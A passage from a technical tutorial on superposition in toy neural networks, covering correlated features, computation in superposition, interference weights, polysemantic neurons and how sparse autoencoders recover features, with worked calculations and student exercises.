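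Even the expectation that different features have nearly perpendicular directions relies on an assumption built into the toy model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a linear readout alone doesn't require nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose one feature has the vector (1, 0) and another has (1, 0.1), which points in almost the same direction. Reading along (1, −10) recovers the first feature exactly and ignores the second, while reading along (0, 10) does the opposite. The readout vector for the first feature is nearly perpendicular to that feature's own vector. The paper also proves that such cases disappear if all the feature and readout vectors have lengths close to 1. The toy model rules them out because its shared matrix W uses the same vector to write and read each feature.

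If researchers knew the true feature directions, they could easily search for polytopes. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the overlap of −1/2 between features in a triangle would stand out. The researchers would still have to explain why the features formed that shape. Features may share a subspace because they rarely occur together or because they are related, like the days of the week. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish these two cases, and either could produce a regular shape.

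## When features occur together

Almost all the results so far assume that features switch on independently, so that knowing one is active doesn't help predict the others. This is probably the toy model's least realistic assumption for language. Some features tend to occur together, as goals, players and a league do in a report of a football match. Others rarely or never do. A noun is singular or plural but not both, and "bank" rarely means a riverside and a lender in the same sentence. Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect sparse features in real data, but none to expect independent ones. They thought correlations were probably essential for understanding superposition in the real world.

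Dropping the assumption that features occur independently also changes the results more than dropping the other simplifications. Setting every active feature to 1, instead of drawing its value from a uniform distribution, moves the boundaries of the phase diagram. Changing which features occur together affects which ones share a dimension, and sometimes whether sharing causes any error.

### Building the sets

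Students only have to rewrite the function that generates the data. In a *correlated set*, a single random draw turns all the features on or off together, and each active feature gets its own value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one such set for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). In an *anticorrelated set*, one draw determines whether the set is active, and a second determines which one feature gets a value.

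Counting how often both features in a pair are active is a better check on this code than a correlation matrix. If a correlated pair is active with probability p, the correlation between its two values is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p). This is only about 0.75 for rare pairs, because the features always appear together but their values are otherwise unrelated. For an anticorrelated pair, the correlation is −3p/(8 − 3p), or about −0.04 at p = 0.1, even though the two features never occur together.

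### The same cross with different neighbours

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent four features in two dimensions. When the features came in two correlated pairs, the two features in each pair ended up at right angles, whereas those in anticorrelated pairs ended up opposite each other.

A cross allows either placement, so students can compare the losses by hand. Two opposite features cause errors only when both are active, and their total squared error then averages 1/3. With equal importance and zero biases, this gives:

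| Data | Partners opposite | Partners at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 2p²/3 | 2p²/3 |
| Two correlated pairs | 2p/3 | 2p²/3 |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | 0 | p²/6 |

In the last row, p is the probability that a pair is active, so each feature has density p/2. For independent features, it makes no difference which feature is assigned to which arrow. For correlated pairs at p = 0.05, putting partners opposite each other gives 20 times the loss of putting them at right angles, even though the four arrows form the same shape.

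The zero in the table doesn't depend on sparsity. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a two-dimensional network whose features are each active on about half the inputs. The network still stores them in antipodal pairs, because features in the same set are never active together. Independent features with uniform values could also share a dimension at p = 0.5, just below the limit of 4/7, but a pair of them would interfere on the quarter of inputs where both are active.

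### Ten active features without interference

The right angles also appear in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. Within each set, the arrows were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between arrows from different sets. The researchers call this arrangement a local almost-orthogonal basis.

If each set is active on 5% of inputs, every non-empty input contains at least ten active features. If the features were independent, having that many active at once would cause a lot of interference in ten dimensions. Here they interfere only when both sets are active, which happens on one input in 400. Only the sets need to be sparsely active, so many features can be active at once.

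If real networks have the same structure, researchers could study one kind of text at a time and treat its features as free of superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that principal component analysis (PCA) would then be a reasonable tool. But the toy model's sets of features don't overlap, whereas "goal" belongs to both football and business plans, so the groups would be much harder to separate in language.

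Correlations also make polysemantic neurons harder to detect. The toy results suggest that the way features are grouped into neurons depends strongly on the data, so separately trained networks could contain the same mixtures of features. Comparing the networks would then not reveal these mixtures, as it could if each network grouped features at random.

### From a hexagon to merged pairs

Six features in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular to their partners without interfering with other features. When Elhage and colleagues trained the network on three correlated pairs, very sparse features formed a hexagon with partners side by side. They add that networks don't arrange six independent features this way. Training probably explains the difference, since Chen and colleagues calculated that the hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon even when very sparse features are independent.

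To see why partners become neighbours, suppose that only the pair (a, b) is active and all the arrows have a squared length of 2/3. The partners are 60 degrees apart, so a's output is (2a + b)/3, which is wrong by a third of the difference between a and b. The next arrow on either side of the pair is 60 degrees from one partner and 120 degrees from the other, so the signals from the two partners largely cancel. The signals at the last two arrows are negative, so the ReLU removes them. The total squared error averages 1/18, or about 0.056, which is the lowest value for any regular hexagon with these neighbours and zero biases. If partners were opposite each other, the best hexagon would have an average error of 5/12, or about 0.42.

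The network can also give both partners the same arrow. Both outputs are then (a + b)/2, and the squared error averages 1/12, or about 0.083. This is worse than the hexagon when one pair is active at a time, but as density rises, the pairs merge anyway:

| Density of each pair | Solution |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
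| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 0.5 | Equivalent to PCA |

This is probably because inputs with several active pairs become common. They make up about 5% of non-empty inputs at a density of 0.05 and about 57% at 0.5. Positive and negative signals then reach the same output together, so the ReLU removes less of the interference and the network behaves more like the linear control.

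When features are correlated, a linear network keeps their principal components. For a pair, these are the sum (a + b)/√2, with variance 7p/12 − p²/2, and the difference (a − b)/√2, with variance p/12. The sum has about seven times the variance of the difference when pairs are rare, and four times at p = 0.5, so a network without room for both does better to keep the sum. Two dimensions can't fit even three perpendicular sums, so for p between 0.25 and 0.5 the network combines merging with superposition.

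Dropping the difference loses information about which partner is stronger, so the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both come out as (0.5, 0.5). The network still represents whether the pair is present, because partners always appear together in training. But if it later receives an image with fur and no ears, (0.8, 0), it outputs 0.4 for both fur and ears.

Arrows in a student's plot may merge because training failed to find a better arrangement, as Elhage and colleagues sometimes saw. They also trained a network on two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, and it learned a PCA-like solution first. The arrows formed an octahedron only later, with features from different sets opposite each other. A student who stops training too early could mistake the first stage for the final result. Merged arrows also don't prove that the features are correlated, since McGrath's "confused"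 solution merges two dense, independent features.

A method that looks for features can also merge them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found this in sparse autoencoders that had fewer units than there were correlated features to find.

### Overlap that helps

Merging loses information in these experiments because the values within a pair are independent. Suppose instead that a and b are always equal. With one hidden dimension, W = [1/√2, 1/√2] and no ReLU, the output for each feature is a/2 + b/2, which equals both a and b, so the network stores two features in one dimension without error. In the output for a, the b/2 term counts as interference by the usual definition because it comes from the other feature, but without it the output would be only a/2.

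Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and show that it works for larger groups. If the features vary along no more than m independent directions, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct all of them exactly. With values measured from their averages, the interference reaching feature i is then

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

which is precisely the part of x_i that its own arrow is too short to supply. Features in real text don't fit into so few directions exactly, but a few principal components often account for much of their variation. The remaining variation still causes false signals, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them. The two mechanisms can therefore work together.

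Filtering out interference takes larger weights than using it constructively. Filtering requires an arrow of length about 1 for every stored feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly n, the number of stored features. With constructive interference, they add up to m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours constructive interference. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, whose features had little in common, weight decay made the network drop the rarer ones. When features are correlated, the network can shorten its arrows without losing as much.

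### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first tested this with 12 on/off features that stand for the months. For each sample, they pick a month at random, convert it to an angle θ on a circle and add a little noise. Month k is then active with probability

σ(5 cos(θ − 2πk/12) − 2), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

using the default settings they list. The chosen month is active about 95% of the time, its neighbours 91% and the month on the opposite side of the circle 0.1%. On average, a sample contains 4.3 active months, so these features are not very sparse.

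They trained a linear network and a ReLU network with different numbers of hidden dimensions. The linear network always keeps the top principal components, which reflect the circle in the data. The ReLU network goes through three stages:

- below six dimensions, it also arranges the months in a circle, so neighbouring months reinforce each other;
- from six to ten dimensions, it forms antipodal pairs, and the ReLU removes the negative interference;
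- at 12 dimensions, every month has its own direction and the circle is gone.

The change at six dimensions makes sense, because the 12 months form six opposite pairs, and six is the smallest number of dimensions that gives each pair its own. January and July appear together in only about 0.5% of samples, compared with 13% if they were independent, so they can share a dimension and rarely collide. The change may be less sharp than this list implies, because in an appendix Prieto and colleagues describe the linear and ReLU networks as similar with two or three dimensions but different at larger sizes.

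### Ten thousand real words

For their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial features with the 10,000 most frequent words left in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in them. The network is the standard ReLU output model, and the researchers still know every true feature.

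January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and in a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. No two of these vectors were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the ReLU is not needed to read them.

Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with. When "Christmas" is the only active word, its output is just 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contain it, its output is closer to 1 when the sample's other words are also active, partly because of words such as "December". If all 12 months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. Other words also improve the output for "Beatles" in 81% of the samples that contain it, though the network hardly reconstructs "Beatles"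 on its own. The band members' surnames help to raise its output, and when they occur without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppress most of the output they would wrongly produce for it.

This lowers the average loss, but it makes the network's output for a word depend partly on which other words are present. The output for "Christmas" will often be too low in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues also found that words with an R² below 0.3 still cluster by meaning, so an arrow's being near those of related words doesn't show that the network has stored the word accurately.

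Filtering is still the more common mechanism, at least by number of words. With 800 dimensions in the network and a recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words despite their overlaps. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group.

### Width, weight decay and the choice of task

Words clustered clearly by meaning with 200 dimensions and more weakly with 800, but weight decay restored the clusters. Frequent words also got more room, so as the network became wider, the months became perpendicular while the rarer Roman numerals still lay in order.

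Longer samples also make constructive interference more useful, because they contain more active words but can be described with fewer principal components. This dependence on sample length weakens the comparison with language models. Two words that appear within 20 paragraphs of each other count as active together here, but a language model doesn't have to represent both at the same position in the text.

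Prieto and colleagues partly addressed this by training a small transformer on the same articles. At each position it had to identify all the words that had appeared so far, and the months again formed a circle. But this task also rewards the network for recovering words, whereas a language model has to predict the next word. The result is consistent with the circles other researchers have found in trained language models, but it doesn't show that correlations caused those circles.

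The task can also cause features to form a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers on a 113-hour clock and another to predict the compass direction between two American cities. No pair of numbers or cities occurred together more often than any other, but the first network arranged its numbers in circles and the second recovered the map. A linear probe on the second network predicted the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the representation that encoded coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part. The task requires this geometry because the network uses the coordinates to calculate its answer. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the arrangement of features depends on the training objective as well as on correlation.

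### What independent data hides

When features are independent, overlap is noise to filter out and the angle between two features has no meaning. Students who do only the standard exercise could easily conclude that this is true of all features. If independent features are also equally common and important, swapping the directions of any two leaves the expected loss unchanged, so training does not favor placing particular features close together.

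The 2022 experiments had already shown that the second conclusion fails for correlated data, and that partners without enough room end up side by side, where their interference is positive. Prieto and colleagues then showed that such overlaps can carry much of the signal, and that correlations among many features at once produce clusters and circles. Elhage and colleagues couldn't have seen this with their pairs, because both the sum and the difference had substantial variance, so merging the partners made them indistinguishable.

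### Shuffling the calendar

A student can see the difference by replacing the data function with the one for the 12 artificial months. With two hidden dimensions, the arrows should form a circle in calendar order. The student then shuffles each month's column of the dataset separately and trains again. Every month is still active on about 36% of samples, but the months are now independent of one another. Any order in the new plot is accidental and should change with the random seed.

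Repeating both runs with six dimensions tests whether months form antipodal pairs. In the calendar data, opposite months can share a dimension almost without error. In the shuffled data, any two months are both active in about 13% of samples. Even with the best bias, sharing a dimension then gives a loss only about 15% lower than dropping one of them. (The earlier limit of 1/3 for on/off features assumed a pair with zero bias.) If pairs still form in the shuffled data, they should match opposite months only by chance.

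To test directly whether the angles are meaningful, the student can return to the two-dimensional networks and randomly reassign the arrows, along with their biases, to the months. For the network trained on shuffled data, this should leave the loss on that data unchanged apart from sampling noise. It should raise the loss for the network trained on the calendar, unless the new order is a rotation or reflection of the old one.

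## From storing features to computing with them

The networks so far had to return the numbers they received, but a layer in a language model also has to produce features that weren't in its input, as in the example of Michael Jordan and basketball. The basic exercise shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but not that a layer can compute more features than it has neurons.

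### A ReLU on the hidden layer

The first follow-up exercise still copies its input, but it adds a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The new ReLU gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, so its units are now neurons. Students can therefore interpret the individual entries of W, which meant little in the basic network.

Elhage and colleagues trained this model with ten features and five neurons, where feature i had importance 0.75^i. Such small networks often get stuck during training, so for each sparsity they trained 1,000 of them and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features are dense, each neuron responds to a single feature. As features become sparser, polysemantic neurons appear, at first alongside neurons that still respond to one feature each.

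Features line up with neurons because the ReLU leaves no negative entries in the hidden vector. Two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. To avoid overlapping, two features therefore have to use different neurons, whereas in the basic network they can use any two perpendicular directions.

Elhage and colleagues admit that this model has a serious weakness. Copying doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so networks learn to bypass it. Suppose one neuron stores an antipodal pair with weights [1, −1]. It computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2), which is zero when only feature 2 is active, so that feature is lost. With a hidden bias of 1, the neuron computes x_1 − x_2 + 1. This is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect, and output biases of −1 and +1 restore the ordinary antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues found that when they included hidden biases, all of them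 became positive in this way. Without hidden biases, a network with enough features could simulate a bias by averaging over many features. A student who adds a hidden bias, expecting a harmless improvement, may therefore lose the alignment that the exercise is supposed to show.

### Absolute values with shared neurons

The second exercise gives the hidden ReLU something to do. Nonzero inputs now lie between −1 and 1, and the network has to output |x_i| for each feature. It has separate matrices for reading and writing:

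h = ReLU(W_1x)

y' = ReLU(W_2h + b)

Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.6, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 0.6, and the output adds them. With three features and six neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that training produced exactly this circuit for each feature.

They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features their own pair. With dense features, each neuron again serves one feature. With sparse features, neurons share, and the network approximates the absolute values of more features than it has separate circuits for. The neurons that serve the most important features tend to stay monosemantic. (The loss can't show how much sharing helped as sparsity rose, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.)

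Many of the shared neurons have one large weight and several small ones. Their strongest activations come almost entirely from the feature with the large weight, while weaker activations could come from any of several features. Elhage and colleagues compare this to neurons in language models that look interpretable in their top examples but much less so at lower activations. The resemblance is only suggestive, but it gives students a good reason to examine a neuron's weaker activations as well as its strongest.

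### Unequal weights and an inhibiting neuron

One of the trained networks used a trick that Elhage and colleagues call *asymmetric superposition*. Suppose one neuron responds to positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and sends the result to both outputs. Whenever one feature is active, the other feature's output therefore receives a false signal of the same size.

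The trained network instead reads the features with weights like [2, −1/2] and writes them with weights [1/2, 2]. Each feature still reaches its own output at the correct strength, since 2 × 1/2 = 1, but the false signals are very unequal. When x_1 = 1, the neuron's value is 2 and output 2 receives a false signal of 4. When x_2 = −1, the neuron's value is 1/2 and output 1 receives a false signal of only 0.25.

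A second neuron then suppresses the large false signal. In the simplest version, it computes ReLU(x_1) and connects to output 2 with a weight of −4. The table shows outputs 1 and 2 in each case.

| Active feature | Target | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| x_2 = −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 1 |

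The unequal weights put nearly all of the interference in one direction, which helps because the inhibiting neuron can remove interference in only one direction. Without that neuron, the unequal weights would look harmful.

Inhibition can overcorrect when both features are active. If x_1 and x_2 are both 1, output 2 receives 3 from the shared neuron and −4 from the inhibiting one. The resulting −1 cancels the 1 it should get from whichever neuron handles positive x_2. Inhibition therefore replaces a frequent positive error with a rarer negative one, and the output ReLU limits the damage from negative errors. Students can recognise the same preference for negative interference that produced antipodal pairs.

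### How many neurons does computing take?

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of new features a layer of m neurons can compute grows much more slowly than exponentially in m. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their main example, the inputs are on/off features and the layer has to compute K pairwise ANDs, each of which is 1 when two particular inputs are both active.

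The proof counts the tasks that the network's parameters have to distinguish. A single architecture must be able to compute any such list of ANDs, given suitable parameters. The same K ANDs can come in K! orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(K!) bits, or roughly K log₂ K. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so at eight bits per weight it needs at least 1,520 neurons. In general, the width has to grow at least as fast as √(K log K). Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m new features, far fewer than they can store. Adler and Shavit show that allowing errors on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, if it is less than half, doesn't change how the bound grows.

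They also give a construction that comes close to the limit, with about √K log K neurons in each of a fixed number of layers. It is exact when at most two inputs are active, but its size grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every list. A network built for one fixed list can be smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the list of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) is the AND of two on/off features. The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. The AND of a pair is then read by averaging all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other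 active inputs sometimes make these neurons fire too, but if few inputs are active, the average keeps this error below a chosen tolerance ε.

For a fixed limit on the number of active features, the required width grows only as (log n)⁸/ε². If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √n/ε², which is still far below one neuron per pair and below Adler and Shavit's bound for arbitrary lists of the same length. Shi and colleagues explain that the results don't conflict because the tasks are different.

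These formulas describe growth, and we can learn little from them about networks of realistic size. As Shi and colleagues note, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.2, dividing by ε² raises this to about 620 billion, ignoring the formula's unknown constant, which is more than the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own neuron. Hänni and colleagues also state that they assume features are on/off and sparse, and they acknowledge that their whole way of looking at computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

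### What training finds, and what comes for free

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the ANDs of all pairs and found a simple solution in which every neuron contributes to every output, unlike the theoretical solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit in which networks trained on selected pairs learned a mechanism from Adler and Shavit's construction, which routes both inputs of an AND to the same group of neurons. Even for ANDs, the learned circuit seems to depend on details of the task.

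Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of features, to within ε, from a wide enough layer with random weights. Later layers need not use these ANDs, so a probe that finds "French and about sport" in a language model's activations may have found something that the model never uses. Students are unlikely to learn this from the toy models, because the loss there rewards the network for representing every feature the students examine.

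### Did 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

One trained network seemed to be a clear example of computation in superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built it for *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. It has 100 sparse input features between −1 and 1, and its 50 neurons have to compute ReLU(x_i) for each one. The naive solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average across all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower. Braun and colleagues called its solution "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

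The reply came from Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2025. They traced the advantage to the path around the neurons. The 100 features enter a space of 1,000 dimensions along fixed random directions, and a residual connection carries them straight to the output. The directions overlap slightly, so each output picks up a little of the other features, and training rewards the neurons for correcting this. For the neurons, the task is the same as learning

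y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also fell back to the naive loss when they trained it further without mixing. Up to a scale of about 0.03, more mixing gave a lower loss, which is hard to explain if the advantage came from computing the 100 ReLUs. They could not fully explain the trained network. Weights they derived from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network's loss.

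In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so there was no mixing left to exploit. Under squared error, the network still learned only half the features. When they replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, the network learned all 100 about equally well.

The fourth power favours sharing because it penalises large errors much more heavily than small ones. Ignoring a feature produces large errors, while sharing neurons produces many small ones. One error of 1 has the same total squared error as 25 errors of 0.2, but under the fourth power the totals are 1 and 0.04. Every exponent above 2 that was tried gave a similar result.

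In the fourth-power solution, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve combinations. Fifty neurons can form more than two million combinations of five, so 100 features can easily each have a different one. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output switched to the second feature. A simplified network with the same combinations and only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for the naive solution.

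The original network therefore probably did not compute in superposition, but the modified one probably does. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work. Some details of the modified network's weights are still unexplained, and its outputs are systematically too small. It is also unclear why squared error led to sharing in the absolute-value model but not here. One possible reason is that the ReLU on the absolute-value model's output removes negative interference, while this network's output is linear.

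The episode is a useful warning to students about baselines. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 functions perfectly, but the loss alone couldn't show where the improvement came from.

### Connections that do no useful work

Superposition also makes a network's weights harder to interpret, even for someone who knows every feature. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows this by treating WᵀW in the basic exercise as a set of connections from input features to output features. The intended circuit copies each feature to itself, so it needs only the diagonal entries. The rest are *interference weights*, which exist only because the features share dimensions.

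The pentagon has five useful connections and 20 interference weights. In its lowest-loss version, each feature has a weight of 1.37 to its own output, 0.42 to each neighbour and −1.11 to each of the other two features. The features are independent, and the task doesn't connect feature 1 to feature 2 or feature 3. But someone who read the circuit from these weights might conclude that feature 1 weakly excites feature 2 and strongly inhibits feature 3. When only one feature is active, deleting any of the 20 interference weights would lower the loss or leave it unchanged.

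Interference weights can be too large to filter out by size. In a second toy model, Olah and colleagues compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to apply a matrix of random connections instead of copying. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Training a second network from a different random start can help separate them, because useful weights tend to agree between the two runs much more than interference weights do. Anthropic's researchers had seen similar patterns in a small language model in 2023.

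A more principled test is to delete each connection and measure whether the loss rises. This is easy for the pentagon, but ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues consider interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general from its weights, and say they study influences on one input at a time largely to avoid the problem. They present all this as preliminary, with low confidence.

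They are also not sure that researchers can safely ignore these connections. Interference weights serve no purpose, but they still affect the output, and an unusual input could activate many of them at once.

### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

A polysemantic neuron is not always a sign of too few neurons, though students may conclude that it is after seeing neurons become polysemantic as the number of features grows. The rotated code is one counterexample. Lecomte and colleagues found another, called incidental polysemanticity, which arises from random starting weights.

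Features can easily end up sharing a neuron by chance. If each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. The expected number falls below one only with about 5,000 neurons. Real training doesn't assign features at random, since sharing a neuron may raise the loss and push features apart. But if sharing doesn't raise the loss, nothing forces them to separate.

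Students can check whether some neurons still respond to more than one feature when a network has more neurons than its task requires. They can train a network with a ReLU hidden layer from several random starts, with a penalty that encourages sparse activations, and count these mixed neurons. A shortage of neurons can't explain any that remain after training. If features are assigned to neurons at random, doubling the number of neurons should roughly halve the number of feature pairs that share a neuron.

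In a language model, nobody can count the features and compare them with the neurons, and a neuron may respond to several meanings for reasons other than superposition or chance. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) consider a neuron that responds to "bank" both as a lender and as a riverside. It might be compressing two unrelated concepts, or it might be responding to the word. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the same word with different meanings consistently produced more neuron overlap than different words with the same meaning. At least some of the overlap that standard measures count as superposition therefore comes from shared spelling.

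According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from other causes.

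## Recovering the features with a sparse autoencoder

In the exercises so far, students could look up every feature's direction in W, but a researcher studying a language model has only the activations. The next exercise, the fifth part of the ARENA set, puts students in that position. They freeze a trained network with five features in two dimensions, generate new sparse inputs, and keep only the two hidden numbers h = Wx for each one. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these points to recover the five feature directions.

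### The SAE and its loss

An SAE has its own hidden units, which researchers call latents. It computes their values f from h, then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average over inputs of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight.

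The toy model's output layer has the form of such an encoder. If W_enc is Wᵀ and b_enc is b, the latents equal the outputs x'. The SAE has to learn a similar encoder without access to W or x.

Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly without learning the features. Two latents could serve as ordinary coordinates, with encoder biases large enough to keep the inputs to both ReLUs positive. The ReLUs would then have no effect, and the decoder bias would subtract what the encoder biases added.

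The penalty rules this out. Suppose the decoder columns have length 1 and there is no decoder bias. To rebuild a point at distance a from the origin, the latents' values must add up to at least a, and they reach this minimum only if every active latent points straight at the point. When a single feature is active, h lies on that feature's arrow, so five latents along the five arrows have the lowest possible penalty on all these inputs. If the latents instead pointed halfway between the arrows, each of these inputs would need two of them, and the penalty would be 24% higher. (Training has to hold the columns at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every latent's value and doubling its column.)

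The penalty also makes the latents' values too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For one active latent whose correct value is a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest when the latent's value f is a − λ/2.

### Dead latents and resampling

A latent dies when its value before the ReLU is negative on every input. Small changes to its encoder weights or bias then don't change the loss, and neither do changes to its decoder column, because the SAE multiplies that column by zero. Gradient descent therefore doesn't update the latent's weights, so it stays dead.

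If the SAE has five latents for five features and one latent dies, one feature no longer has its own latent. The SAE could still rebuild that feature from the two latents 72 degrees to either side, but the sparsity penalty would be more than three times as high as with a dedicated latent.

Resampling solves this by giving new weights, at intervals during training, to latents that have not fired recently. The new direction can be random, or it can be copied from an activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. Copying works especially well here because the worst reconstructions tend to come from the missing feature, and when that feature is active alone, the activation points exactly along its direction. After a few rounds of resampling, the SAE's five directions line up with the five columns of W.

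### Why it works here

The toy model meets every condition the method needs. Its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions because it was designed with a linear encoder and sparse inputs. The student knows there are five directions, so they can tell that a dead latent is a fault. They can also check the result by calculating the cosine similarity between each decoder column and each column of W, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

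Even so, the SAE recovers the features' directions better than their values. In a pentagon, the unit vectors of a feature's two neighbours add up to 0.618 times its own unit vector. Any encoder row that responds to the feature therefore also responds to at least one neighbour, and only a negative bias can remove this response. The bias also removes the response to the feature itself when its value is small, as it does in the toy model's own output. The SAE also cannot undo the pentagon's collisions, in which different inputs produce the same h.

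The SAE can also recover only the features the network stored. If the student freezes a model whose arrows form a cross instead of a pentagon, the fifth feature has no arrow for the fifth latent to recover. Resampling will keep restarting that latent, and it may then settle between two perpendicular arrows. When both of those features have the same value, one latent pointing halfway between them incurs a 29% smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents, so the penalty can favor learning a combination of features.

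### When the SAE learns combinations

In 2024, researchers looked for this fault in the earlier network that stores two sets of mutually exclusive features as a cross, with x_1 opposite x_2 and y_1 opposite y_2. Each input has one active feature from each set. They trained SAEs on the hidden layer with many combinations of λ and learning rate. Most of the SAEs learned diagonal directions, so a typical latent stood for a pair such as "x_2 and y_1".

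We can calculate which directions the penalty favours. The table gives the average total activity of four latents, assuming arrows of length 1 and exact reconstruction.

| Inputs | Latents along the features | Latents along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two active features with equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two active features with independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| As in the second row, but 75% of inputs have only one active feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

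When two features are always active, the diagonals have the lower penalty, and the SAEs did tend to learn them. But the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly with independent values, where the diagonals' advantage is smaller, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Adding a penalty on overlap between decoder columns didn't help, because four latents along the features overlap with one another exactly as much as four along the diagonals.

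The last row shows a different fault: training often misses the true features even though they would give a lower loss. By this calculation, the true features have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. At 75%, SAEs found the true features more often, but no setting found them reliably.

Readers objected that the SAE had not failed, because the activations don't determine which features the researchers started with. This is correct when the values are equal, because every hidden point then lies on a diagonal, and four diagonal features that switch on one at a time would produce the same data. One of the researchers accepted the objection.

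The objection is weaker when the values are independent. The hidden points then fill a square, and the two coordinates vary independently only along the original axes, so a method that looked for independent coordinates could find those axes. The SAE's loss instead rewards low total activity, and the diagonals give lower total activity than the original axes.

### Feature absorption

Combinations are also a problem when one feature implies another. Suppose the parent feature is "names a colour" and the child feature is "is the word *red*". The child never occurs without the parent. Let their directions be perpendicular, and let each have the value 1 whenever it is active.

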